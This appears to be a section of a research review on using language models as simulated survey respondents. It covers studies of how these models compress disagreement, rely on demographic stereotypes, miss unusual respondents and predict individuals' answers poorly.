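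On abortion, GPT-4 put more than 95% of its probability on one option in about 80% of the subgroups. Only 40% of the real subgroups agreed that strongly. On immigration, the figure was close to 100% for GPT-4 and the two larger Llama models, and 30% for people. The real difference is probably even greater, because the survey's 6,475 respondents averaged only about 16 per subgroup, and a subgroup with one respondent is always unanimous.

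On abortion, GPT-4 left out much of the population's disagreement. A score for matching individuals would have hidden this, because the omission raised the score. When Li and colleagues weighted the subgroups by size, GPT-4's expected match was 0.49, compared with 0.44 for a perfect copy of the real distributions and 0.56 for always giving each subgroup's majority answer.

The totals also changed with the amount of detail in the descriptions. When the descriptions mentioned only sex, or sex with race and education, GPT-4 mostly answered that abortion should always be a woman's choice, which was also the real majority answer, chosen by half of the respondents. When the researchers added religion and then combined the subgroups in their true proportions, the most common answer became that the law should allow abortion only after rape or incest or when the woman's life is in danger. Fewer than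 a quarter of the real respondents chose that. Totals from a real survey can't change in this way, because the sample contains the same women however an analyst divides it.

A model could produce such a contradiction even if its estimates of every group's opinions were exactly right. In a hypothetical country, 60% of people are religious. Of these, 55% favour restricting abortion, compared with 10% of everyone else, so overall support is 37%. If the descriptions of respondents leave out religion, a model that always gives the most likely answer will oppose restrictions every time, which puts support at 0%. If the descriptions include religion, the model will favour restrictions for every religious respondent and oppose them for everyone else, so adding a true and relevant fact moves the estimate from too low to 60%, which is too high.

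### Tests by polling organisations

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center published its own test of digital twins, simulated respondents built from information about real individuals. Smith and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins did a poor job of estimating public opinion, with especially large errors for some subgroups, including Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that simulated respondents tended to make some answers look nearly universal and to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. Ratto (2026) found in *When LLMs Speak for Groups* that in ten American and Canadian surveys, three leading models predicted groups' answers less accurately than a baseline that gave every group the survey's average.

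Verasight has run a longer series of tests. It sells surveys of its own human panel, so it has a commercial reason to want silicon samples to fail. But it publishes examples of its prompts, which makes the work easier to check, and some of its results are quite favourable to silicon sampling.

Verasight surveyed 2,000 Americans and had GPT-5.2 simulate each of them for *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026). On 52 questions that allowed only one answer, the simulated share choosing an option was off by an average of 14.5 percentage points. The error was 12.1 points on politics and 23.4 on health care. The model did worse when respondents could choose several options. One option that 40% of people selected appeared in none of the simulated answers.

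Morris and Leff also concluded that the model avoided extreme percentages. This seems to contradict Pew's finding about nearly universal answers, but the regression they based it on is compatible with that finding. When they regressed the simulated percentages on the real ones, the slope was 0.82 instead of 1. That slope is the correlation between the two sets of percentages multiplied by the ratio of the simulated spread to the real spread. If the correlation were 0.7, for example, a slope of 0.82 would mean that the simulated percentages were 17% more spread out than the real ones. With average errors of 14.5 points, the correlation was surely well below 1, which could explain the slope even if the model didn't avoid extremes.

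### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tried to build the best silicon sample they could. They drew 1,000 people from census records and used data from about 15,000 Verasight interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news. They then asked GPT-5.4 how likely each person was to choose each answer to 16 questions. The average error was 6.6 points, but it varied enormously:

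| Question | Average error (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Which party to vote for in Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Whether military operations in Iran are a good use of money | 4.6 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| Whether to consider a candidate from a new party | 10.1 |
| Tax cuts or social spending | 11.0 |
| How much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

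The first two errors are about as small as those of a real poll of 1,000 people. These are also among the questions American pollsters ask most often, so the model had probably read many of the results. Morris and colleagues add that party, ideology and past vote almost determine the answers. The second explanation fits the rest of the table better, because the error was modest for the Iran operations, which were recent, and large for Washington statehood, which is an old debate. Someone's party is a good guide to what they think of the president but a poor guide to how closely they follow the news.

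The errors were larger within parties than in the country as a whole. They averaged 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because the model put both too close to an even split. This is the opposite of the excessive agreement that Li and colleagues found. It may be partly because Morris and colleagues predicted their simulated people's party, ideology and past vote with separate models, which could easily produce more conservative Democrats and liberal Republicans than really exist. Asking for probabilities instead of a single answer also allows a simulated respondent to be undecided. A silicon sample can therefore contain too much disagreement in one place and too little in another.

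All these questions concerned opinions that people already held when researchers ran the simulations. Forecasting an election is a stricter test, because the result can't be in the model's training data. Five weeks before the 2026 midterms, Verasight used OpenAI's GPT-6-sol to simulate 1,000 people in each of 14 states with competitive Senate races. The simulations' root-mean-square error, a measure that gives extra weight to large misses, was 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for averages of real polls from the same day. The simulations correctly predicted nine of the 14 winners, and the polls ten.

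Much of the difference came from a general lean towards Republicans: on average, the silicon samples were 5.7 points too favourable to them and the polls 3.8. Without that lean, the errors would have been about 6.0 and 5.1 points, and with only 14 races, a gap that size could easily be due to chance. The silicon samples were slightly worse than the polls in this election, but they cost far less than interviewing people in 14 states.

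The simulation was less accurate for subgroups. Compared with a large survey of voters, it generally got the direction of differences between demographic groups right but understated their size. It was least accurate for young people, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. The model can infer little from these people's party and past votes, much as with the independents in Argyle and colleagues' study.

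### Why disagreement disappears

Li and colleagues think models give the most likely answer because they are trained to be right as often as possible, and always giving the majority view matches more people than any other strategy.

The argument is correct for a model that scores a point for each match, but the first stage of training doesn't work that way. A model learning to predict text pays a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If a sentence continues one way 60% of the time and another way 40% of the time, the average penalty is

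−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

which is smallest at q = 0.6. A model that was nearly certain of the first continuation would pay heavily whenever the second occurred. Predicting text should therefore teach a model to reproduce the disagreement in that text, though this may differ from the disagreement in the population.

Post-training is a more likely cause. When training rewards a model for each complete reply, the model can earn a higher reward by always giving the reply that raters like most often. Companies also train their models not to express views the companies consider unacceptable. That training might explain why nobody in the simulated Singapore condoned wife-beating, but not why nearly everyone agreed that immigrants fill important jobs.

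The evidence for these explanations is indirect. A tendency to give the likeliest answer would explain both the excessive agreement and the inconsistent totals in Li and colleagues' data. Their smallest Llama model was also less uniform and somewhat less accurate than the larger ones. That would fit a trade-off between variety and accuracy, but it may just reflect the smaller model's greater uncertainty about the answers. All four models had gone through post-training, so the study can't separate its effects from those of learning to predict text. Researchers would have to simulate the same respondents with a model before and after post-training to separate them.

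Researchers have tested a third explanation more directly, which is that the personas are too thin. A few demographic facts leave out most of what shapes an opinion, so adding detail might make simulated respondents more realistic. Morris and colleagues report that in an earlier Verasight study, adding people's voting history and their opinion of tariffs, along with a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, improved the estimates for some questions and worsened them for others. In their own study, step-by-step reasoning reduced the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Increasing the sample from 500 to 5,000 simulated people reduced the error only from 6.8 to 6.7, and combining GPT with Claude made practically no difference.

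Some extra information removed disagreement. When Morris and colleagues included current news and an estimate of national opinion in the prompt, the simulated people all moved towards the national figures, as if each had been told to match them.

These tests mostly measured errors in totals, so they don't settle how much of the spread richer descriptions could restore. But if a model gives its best guess for each profile, the attributes would have to explain 81% of the variance in people's answers for the standard deviation of the model's answers to reach 90% of the real one. Few descriptions of a person explain nearly that much on most questions. A model would do better to vary its answers between people with the same profile, but this requires an estimate of how much those people disagree. Randomness in generating replies isn't enough. Lam and colleagues used ordinary random sampling and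 simulated every respondent 30 times, yet on seven ethical questions they never got more than one distinct answer.

### Predicting experiments without realistic spread

Defenders of silicon samples can reply that many uses don't require realistic disagreement. A company choosing between two advertisements, or a health agency choosing between two vaccine messages, mainly needs to know which will work better on average.

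The best evidence for this comes from a 2026 study in *Nature* by Ashokkumar and colleagues. According to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, they collected 70 experiments that had tested messages on almost 120,000 people in the United States. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents, along with the messages and survey questions, and asked it to estimate how these people would respond under each condition. GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real results, even though the model is several generations old.

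Experimental results are in one way easier to predict than survey results. An experiment's effect is the difference between two averages, so errors that affect both equally cancel out. If a model overestimates support for a policy by 15 points both among people who read a message and among people who didn't, its estimate of the message's effect can still be exactly right. The simulated respondents don't need to disagree with one another, as long as their average moves by the right amount.

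This is a good answer to the claim that silicon samples are useless. It is also evidence against the idea that models only repeat conventional answers, since repeating them wouldn't predict which of two messages will change more minds. GPT-4 must have picked up some patterns in what persuades Americans. Bickley warns that predicting how people respond doesn't necessarily mean understanding why they behave as they do. Still, we would expect a model that understood people's values to know, among other things, what persuades them.

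A strong correlation doesn't show that the estimated effects are the right size, because doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged. An average effect can also hide disagreement. If a message makes half of its readers more supportive of abortion and the other half less supportive by the same amount, the average effect is zero. A model that predicts zero will be right about the average but miss the shifts in both halves.

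The spread of answers also matters when researchers use a silicon sample to plan a real experiment. The number of participants needed to detect an effect of a given size is proportional to the variance of their answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a point on a scale with a standard deviation of 2, researchers need about 250 people per group. If they expected a standard deviation of 0.5 based on a silicon sample, a reduction roughly as large as the one Lam and colleagues measured, they would recruit only 16 per group.

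## Group labels as knowledge or stereotype

A model's correct estimate of a group's average answer may reflect detailed knowledge of the group or a common belief about it that happens to be right. Most people would guess that Swedes trust the police more than Bulgarians do. Surveys show that this is correct, but few of the people who guess it have seen the figures. A model's estimate could likewise come from survey reports or from Sweden's general reputation, and comparing the estimate with the survey average can't show which.

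Researchers can learn more by changing the prompt or the comparison:

- They can swap the label, for example by describing a Bulgarian as a Swede and leaving the rest of the profile alone. If the answers change, the model is using the label, though someone who knew both countries well would change their answers too.
- They can add true details about the person. These should help a model that knows how opinions vary within the group, but they make no difference to a fixed expectation about the group as a whole.
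- They can compare the model with a simple baseline, such as the average of the whole survey or of neighbouring countries. A model that knows what sets a group apart should beat an estimate that ignores it.
- They can check the size of the differences between groups. A stereotype tends to exaggerate whatever a group has a reputation for.

### What a country's name contributes

Wang (2026) used all four tests in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*. The experiment used 42 questions from the European Social Survey, on subjects such as trust, immigration, gay rights, health and happiness, and included 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 (seven billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (eight billion), simulated every respondent. A full profile contained 20 attributes, including country, age, education, income, household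 and political leaning.

For each question, Wang averaged the simulated answers by country and correlated the 30 averages with the real ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the simulated averages rose and fell exactly in line with the real ones, and 0 would mean no relation. The table gives Qwen's median correlation over the 42 questions for different profiles:

| Contents of the profile | Median correlation |
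| --- | --- |
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| Country only | 0.52 |
| Gender, age, birth year and country | 0.52 |
| All 20 attributes | 0.44 |
| All attributes except country and region | 0.34 |

Nearly all the improvement came from giving the model the country's name. No further detail consistently raised the correlation, and information about politics and economic circumstances slightly lowered it. Household income alone accounted for most of the drop caused by economic information, and it worsened results even on questions about income. This may be because the profiles stated income as a decile, which is a rank within the respondent's own country. A model that treated the decile as an absolute measure of wealth would have added differences between countries that have little to do with how rich they are.

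The profiles in the last row don't name a country, but their other details partly reveal it, so the 0.34 is less surprising than it looks. A simple classifier given only those details identified the right country 29% of the time, compared with 3% by chance, mainly from the wording of the education and family categories.

In the swapped-label test, every respondent received the name of a wrong country. Wang reports these results for the 29 questions whose scales run in the usual direction. The median correlation with the respondents' real country was 0.56 with the right name, 0.40 with no name and 0.34 with a wrong name, so a wrong name made the simulated answers less accurate than no name. But the simulated averages matched the falsely named country hardly any better than the real one. If the model had answered for whatever country the prompt named, their correlation with that country should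 have been about 0.56.

The two countries' real averages were practically unrelated on a typical question, so the model must have combined the false name with clues from the rest of the profile. This is hard to reconcile with Wang's conclusion that the name acts as an assumption that personal details do not revise, because the details had some effect, at least when they pointed to a different country.

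On 11 of the 42 questions, the model ranked the countries backwards. The worst case, with a correlation of −0.82, was whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. The model mostly had the right associations but misread the scale. Ten of the 11 questions have scales that run against the direction of the question, as when 1 stands for strong agreement, and the prompts gave only a range of numbers, such as 1 to 5. When Wang repeated 22 questions with the ends of the scale named in words, the median correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.65. Naming the country now improved the ranking on eight of ten reversed questions, whereas before it had tended to make the ranking worse.

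Even where the model ranked the countries well, its estimates of their averages were inaccurate. The simulated averages were too high in all 30 countries, by 0.4 points in Finland and 1.4 points in Bulgaria, and they varied between countries only 28% as much as the real averages. Wang compared the model with a baseline that estimates each country's average from the other countries in its region. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the baseline's typical error was 0.056 and the model's was 0.180. The baseline was more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. The two ranked countries about equally well, with scores of 0.55 for the baseline and 0.52 for the model when it had only the country's name.

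This comparison slightly favors the baseline, which used real answers to the same questions, while the model had to infer what the numbers meant. But that advantage is a weaker explanation for the ranking result. If the model had detailed information about Portugal, it should have placed Portugal more accurately than someone who knew only about the countries around it.

Country may be the most useful fact in the profile, and relying on it would then be good judgement, not stereotyping. Wang answers that a model that weighed the facts properly wouldn't lose accuracy when given more true ones. That is reasonable, but the models could also have lost accuracy because they handle long descriptions poorly. Both are small and date from 2024, and the leading models of 2026 are much better at using a long description. Wang accepts that the experiment doesn't separate accurate knowledge of a country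 from a stereotype.

### Profiles that belong to someone else

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026; a different Wang) reports a similar test on individuals, with larger and newer models. The models simulated the answers of 1,000 members of Pew's panel to 63 questions about economic inequality, and those of 1,513 other Americans to 27 questions about national identity. Each prompt contained eight of the person's real answers to other questions, and most also contained a demographic profile with up to 15 fields. The main results come from 11 models with between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters.

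The researchers then shuffled the profiles, so a prompt might combine a young atheist's eight answers with the age, religion and income of an elderly Baptist. They could then sort the same simulated answers by the respondents' real profiles or by the profiles in the prompts. More of the differences between groups appeared when they sorted by the profiles in the prompts. These differences therefore came mainly from the labels, even though the prompts also contained the respondents' own opinions.

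Following the label can be reasonable. A good statistician given the same prompt, with no reason to doubt the profile, would also use the label, because religion and income contain information that eight answers don't. The result matters more for how researchers check silicon samples. They often test whether a sample reproduces known differences, such as those between Democrats and Republicans. *Necessary for What?* points out that a model which answers from the label alone can pass that test.

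Giving the models a respondent's own profile barely improved their predictions of that respondent's answers. It did improve their estimates of national opinion, but most of that improvement remained when the researchers substituted a stranger's census record or an invented persona. The correct profile was necessary only for comparisons between groups.

The evidence in *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) points more clearly to stereotypes. The study also swapped demographic fields and found that the models reacted to every field they received, which produced differences between groups that the human data did not support. Someone who knew the population would ignore the fields that make no difference to the answer.

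### The overall average as a baseline

Ratto's ten American and Canadian surveys cover health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. Three leading models answered for groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. They did worse than a baseline that assumed the groups don't differ and gave each one the survey's overall average.

This baseline is harder to beat than it sounds. Suppose 52% of graduates and 48% of non-graduates support a policy. Using the overall average of about 50% for both groups gives an error of two points for each. A model that estimates 60% and 50% ranks the groups correctly, but its errors are eight points and two, so it does worse than the baseline. Researchers have to subtract a model's overall error before they can tell whether it captures how the groups differ. Overall error is unlikely to explain Ratto's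 results, though, because the models also rarely reproduced which groups differed most.

The errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Pollsters already struggle to reach these people, and companies that sell simulated respondents sometimes present their product as a solution. Pew's digital twins similarly had especially large errors for Black adults, although Smith and colleagues found large errors for Republicans too.

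Unusual combinations of attributes are a useful test because two stereotypes conflict. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, had 18 models predict the policy opinions of people in the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey. On every issue, the predictions depended heavily on the party in the profile. The researchers found much less evidence that the models used the other information in the profile accurately. Accuracy fell substantially for uncommon groups such as Black Republicans.

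Part of that fall may instead occur because people whose race and party usually go with different opinions disagree with one another more than members of most groups do, which would make them hard for anyone to predict. A fair test would compare the model with a baseline from the same group, such as the majority answer among Black Republicans.

Shor and colleagues also changed the order in which the prompt listed a person's attributes, without changing the attributes themselves. This could shift the estimate of national opinion by ten percentage points or more. Such a shift is hard to reconcile with stable knowledge of how each kind of American thinks, because the reordered prompt describes the same person.

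### Members' answers and outsiders' portrayals

People outside a group write much of the text about it that models are trained on. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) looked for the effects of this. On nine questions, they compared the answers models gave as members of a demographic group with the members' own answers and with outsiders' portrayals of them. They reported that the models could reproduce the outsiders' portrayals instead of the members' answers, and that the models also understated differences of opinion within groups.

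This design is better than a comparison with survey averages at separating knowledge from stereotype, because it measures both what members of a group say and what outsiders imagine they would say. If a model's answer resembles what sighted people imagine a blind person would say, but blind people say something else, the model is unlikely to have learned it from blind people.

Outsiders can be surprisingly bad at judging who holds which values. In *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 681 people rated how similar replies to requests for advice were to their own thoughts, and filled in a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten basic values. The researchers had asked GPT-4o to write replies that expressed particular values, but only 11% of these matched the intended value when checked against people's own scores. In samples from two earlier collections of texts, 5% of the crowd-workers'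 labels and 10% of the automatic labels held up. A single reply is a noisy indicator of anyone's values, so some of these failures are probably due to chance. Still, GPT-4o's idea of what a traditional person would say seems to be about as unreliable as the crowd-workers' idea.

Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari examined whole countries in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. The human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, as Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, recounts. They had rated statements about six values: care, equality, proportionality (rewards according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers asked several OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would respond, and repeated every question ten times.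 They combined the errors on the six values v into one distance per country:

distance = √( Σ [model's estimate(v) − people's average(v)]² )

The distance was largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated how much people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia care about morality overall, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate the importance of care and authority in the West. They underestimated equality and purity in most countries, and by more in less Westernised ones. The same study included tests of Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama.

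"Stereotype" may not be the right word for this. A common Western stereotype of Morocco or Nigeria is that people there are devout and traditional, and a model that relied on it should have overestimated purity. The models may instead have applied their own fairly secular defaults to everyone. Zewail and colleagues meant a different kind of stereotype, in which people credit groups like their own with more virtue than other groups. That fits the overall pattern better, although it doesn't explain why the models underestimated purity almost everywhere.

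Some of the pattern may also come from how people use rating scales. If respondents in one country tend to agree strongly with most statements, all six of their averages will be high, and a model that doesn't adjust for this will seem to underrate their morals. The researchers ruled out the simplest language problem by surveying 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries in local languages and prompting the models in the same languages. The underestimates remained. They also found the same pattern with another theory of morality, using data from 63 countries. Neither check controls for national differences in how readily people agree with survey statements.

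Western countries may also have been easier for the models to get right, as developed societies were in the 90-society study of everyday norms. The human samples came from the internet, so they probably overrepresent educated people with international connections. If such people hold more Western values than others in their countries, the models' errors for the general population could be larger.

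### Why differences come out too large or too small

Smith and colleagues found that Pew's digital twins exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. *Necessary for What?* also simulated members of Pew's panel from their profiles and earlier answers, but found that the models made groups look too similar. The studies used different models and questions, but how they collected the answers probably matters too. Pew's twins filled in questionnaires as the people they represented. *Necessary for What?* recorded the probability each model assigned to every option and averaged these probabilities over the group.

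When a model has to pick one option, it can exaggerate some differences between groups and erase others. In Pew's survey on abortion, 71% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats said "morally wrong". If every simulated person gives their party's most common answer, the gap grows from 47 points to 100. White evangelicals and Black Protestants were 31 points apart, at 78% and 47%, but "morally wrong" was the most common answer in both groups, so the gap between them would shrink to zero.

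Probabilities can instead understate the differences between groups, because an uncertain model gives similar estimates for every group. This may have happened with Verasight's simulated Democrats and Republicans.

A stereotype exaggerates differences in its own way, by giving too much weight to the answers that set a group apart. Let p(k) be the share of the group that chooses option k, and let q(k) be the share in the group people compare it with. A simple model of a stereotype is

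stereotyped share(k) = p(k) × [p(k) ÷ q(k)], rescaled so that the shares add up to 100%

Applied to the abortion figures, this gives:

| Group | Morally wrong | Not a moral issue | Morally acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans, actual | 71% | 19% | 10% |
| Republicans, stereotyped | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Democrats, actual | 24% | 42% | 33% |
| Democrats, stereotyped | 4% | 44% | 52% |

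On abortion, a stereotype and a habit of giving the majority answer lead to nearly the same result for Republicans, but not for Democrats. The majority answer among Democrats is that abortion is not a moral issue, but the stereotyped Democrat calls it acceptable, because Republicans are least likely to give that answer. Researchers could use questions like this one to tell the two kinds of exaggeration apart.

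Accuracy also depends on the topic. Han and colleagues found that GPT-4o greatly exaggerated the differences in values between left and right, and also exaggerated how much men and women differ on conformity and tradition. People write a lot about these contrasts, and much less about whether Finns or Poles feel safer walking home at night. Wang's models did badly on safety but reached correlations near 0.80 on trust in the police, parliament and the courts. Wang suggests, after seeing the results, that the models pick up a country's public reputation but not how people there describe their own lives. When little is written about a topic, a model has little basis for giving different answers for different countries.

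Studies disagree about the topics on which models most distort differences between groups. In *Necessary for What?*, the models preserved differences in circumstances such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes to government and inequality. The errors were worst for religious and ethnic groups. Ratto found that on some questions the models erased differences in access to services and other lived experiences, while they exaggerated differences by education, sex and race. These findings may be compatible, because savings and debts are fairly easy to guess from income, which the profile often states, while access to services depends on things a short profile leaves out.

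Some compression is sensible when a model is uncertain how countries differ, as Qwen was for everyday norms. Its correlation of 0.44 would justify predicting differences about 44% as large as the real ones, so its predicted differences, at 28%, were too small. The much larger models in the 90-society study spread societies out more than their accuracy justified. Compressed estimates may therefore need to be spread out in one study and compressed further in another.

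Ratto reports that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so models don't share a single bias that researchers could remove. Larger models won't necessarily represent groups more accurately, since the flattened and reversed attitudes in *Necessary for What?* persisted as models grew.

### Stereotypes that are partly accurate

Many stereotypes exaggerate real differences. Anyone who assumes that a Republican considers abortion wrong will be right about seven times in ten, and that assumption is both a stereotype and knowledge. A defender of the models could say that they have a lot of this rough knowledge, that most people's knowledge of other groups is no better, and that calling it a stereotype adds only disapproval.

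Some good evidence supports this view. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared preregistered predictions with a new survey, so the model couldn't have recalled the results. For three of the four attributes tested, the simulated respondents correctly predicted which questions would divide people and in which direction. If a stereotype predicts answers to new questions, it reflects at least something general about the groups.

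The attribute that failed was ideology. It had also failed in a pilot study, where the model got the direction right on only 12 of 32 questions, slightly fewer than the 16 expected by chance. The new survey included questions on which liberals and conservatives have no well-known positions, such as how often residents walk. Detailed knowledge of how liberals and conservatives live would cover these questions, but a stereotype about national politics may not. This could explain why ideology failed even though models rely heavily on party and seem to have learned strong associations with liberals and conservatives.

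Getting the direction of a group difference right is a low standard, because a crude stereotype can meet it. Correctly estimating the size of the differences, including small ones, would be stronger evidence of partly accurate knowledge. A model should also do well on groups that don't fit the stereotype, such as Black Protestants on abortion, and adjust its predictions by about the right amount when given more information about a person. So far, the studies have mostly found that models do poorly on these tests, though many of the studies used small or old models.

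The most informative questions would be those on which a group's reputation is wrong. These certainly exist. Terracciano and colleagues showed in 2005 that people largely agree about the character of different nations, but that their beliefs do not match the personality traits measured in those nations. Wang compares this with a model that can tell countries apart without representing any of them, and calls for experiments that vary knowledge and stereotype separately. Researchers could survey the members of each group g, ask outsiders what they think those members would say, and fit the model's estimates to both:

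model's estimate(g) = a + b × members' average(g) + c × outsiders' guess(g)

If b were close to 1 and c close to 0, the model's answers would match what members think, even where outsiders get it wrong. If c were large and b close to 0, the model would be repeating outsiders' beliefs. If both were well above 0, its answers would reflect a stereotype along with some real knowledge of the group. The method works only if outsiders' beliefs about the chosen groups differ enough from members' views, since otherwise the two effects can't be separated, however accurate the model is.

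## Simulated respondents compared with real individuals

A silicon sample can match the answer distribution of every question in a survey and still consist largely of people who don't exist. Imagine a town where 80% of residents want shops to open on Sundays and 80% want schools to drop morning prayers. The same 20% dissent on both questions, because they all belong to one strict church. A simulation that gets both totals right but draws each answer separately would produce the following:

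| Views | Real residents | Simulated residents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority view on both questions | 80% | 64% |
| Dissent on Sunday opening only | 0% | 16% |
| Dissent on prayers only | 0% | 16% |
| Dissent on both | 20% | 4% |

Nearly a third of the simulated residents hold a combination of views that nobody in the town holds, and four fifths of the churchgoers are missing. Any score calculated one question at a time would still be perfect. The problem gets worse with more questions, because if the churchgoers dissented together on ten, each simulated resident would have about one chance in ten million of sharing all their views.

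### The respondent coverage gap

Kumagae and Kaneko designed their respondent coverage gap, published in October 2026, to detect missing people of this kind. They treat each respondent as a list of answers and measure how far apart two lists are. For a question answered on a scale, the distance is the difference between the two answers divided by the length of the scale. For a question with unordered options, it is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they differ. The distance between two people is the average over the questions both answered.

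For every real person, they find the closest simulated person. They then take the 95th percentile of these distances, which only the 5% of people with the poorest matches exceed. Write this as D(real → simulated), and write D(real → other real) for the same figure when each person's closest match has to be another real person. Then

respondent coverage gap = D(real → simulated) ÷ D(real → other real)

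A value of 1 means the simulated people resemble the real ones as closely as a fresh sample of real people would. At 1.25, the people who are hardest to match are 25% further from their nearest simulated counterpart than they would be from their nearest real one.

A companion measure starts from the simulated people and checks whether each of them resembles anybody real:

off-support ratio = D(simulated → real) ÷ D(real → other real)

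An off-support ratio above 1 indicates simulated people unlike anyone in the survey. If the ratio is below 1 while the coverage gap is above 1, the simulated people are clustered around typical respondents, and the unusual respondents have no match.

Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions each from the World Values Survey (2,594 American respondents) and the 2024 American National Election Studies (5,453 respondents). They formed hundreds of groups of people who shared up to eight attributes, such as women in their thirties, and had six models simulate 100 members of each group. The models answered one question at a time and saw up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers. As a check, the researchers replaced the simulated people with real ones, and the coverage gap was 1.00 on both surveys.

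They compared the models with three statistical baselines. The first draws each answer separately from the group's real totals, as in the imaginary town. The second, a Gaussian copula, also reproduces how strongly each pair of answers is linked. The third assumes every group contains two types of people, each with its own totals.

| | World Values Survey: coverage gap | Same, after correcting totals | Off-support ratio | Election survey: coverage gap | Off-support ratio |
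| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.99 | 1.35 | 1.21 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.01 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.15 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.85 |
| Separate draws | 1.16 | | 0.99 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
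| Linked pairs | 1.04 | | 0.95 | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Two types | 1.11 | | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.95 |

All six models did worse than separate draws, even though such draws contain no information about which opinions go together. On both surveys, the respondents simulated by Gemini, Gemma and Llama clustered too closely around typical respondents. On the election survey, the other three models produced people unlike any real respondent.

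The comparison favours the baselines, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they used for scoring. When they fitted the baselines to other members of the same groups, the gap for linked pairs on the World Values Survey rose from 1.05 to 1.09 in the groups large enough for this test. The models still did worse than every baseline, except that Llama tied with separate draws on the election survey. Even with this change, the baselines used real answers to the same questions, while the models had only a list of attributes.

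The column with corrected totals allows a fairer test of how answers combine within a person. The researchers adjusted each model's answers until every question had the right distribution in every group, which removes the baselines' advantage on totals. All the models then beat separate draws, so they had learned something about which opinions go together, but not much. The correction brought them between 7% and 27% of the way from separate draws to linked pairs on the World Values Survey, and between 11% and 45% on the election survey.

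Showing the models all of a simulated person's earlier answers reduced the coverage gap for every model on both surveys, and in two of the 12 cases brought it clearly below that of separate draws. More reasoning before each answer helped GPT-5.4 nano, though most of the improvement came from going from no reasoning to a little. The larger GPT-5.4 did better than nano, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Flash-Lite on the election survey but not on the other one. No setting brought any model level with linked pairs. Simulating more people reduced the gap very slowly. With 10,000 simulated people per group instead of 100, the three models tested still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13, while separate draws reached 1.00.

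A more familiar check would not have detected any of this. Williams and colleagues proposed a score for whether a simulation reproduces the relations between questions, based on how group averages rise and fall together. On the World Values Survey, separate draws scored 0.994, and two halves of the real sample scored 0.995 against each other. Shuffling the answers to each question among the members of each group would leave this score unchanged, even though it would destroy every individual's set of views.

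### Guessing one person's answers

The coverage gap compares a group of simulated respondents with a group of real people, so a simulated respondent may count as a good match for someone it was not meant to represent. A stricter test pairs each simulated respondent with the real person whose attributes the model received and counts how often the two give the same answer.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) ran this test on 16 questions from the World Values Survey in 63 countries and 10 from the General Social Survey. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama. Their main baseline was a lookup table that gives the most common answer among people with the same demographics, or among a broader group if too few people match. They built the table from half the respondents and scored it on the other half.

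On the World Values Survey, the table predicted 38.8% of answers correctly. The models predicted 17.0% to 24.9% correctly when they had to give a single answer, 13.9 to 21.8 points worse than the table. On the General Social Survey, the table predicted 58.9% correctly. The best models tied with it, and an ordinary logistic regression on the same demographics reached 62.2%.

The large deficit on the World Values Survey is partly due to the scoring, which gave no credit for near misses even though many of the questions have long scales. When Chen and colleagues gave credit for near misses, the best model's average error was 1.83 scale points, about 5% higher than the table's 1.74.

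The same models were much better at predicting overall results than individuals' answers. When they stated a percentage for each option instead of choosing one, their combined answers came close to the real American distributions, but their predictions of individuals did not improve.

Chen and colleagues also found that the models' simulated answers depended far too much on demographics. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' actual confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. This is partly because the models gave a single best guess for each profile, but the percentages they gave also depended too much on demographics, though usually to a lesser degree.

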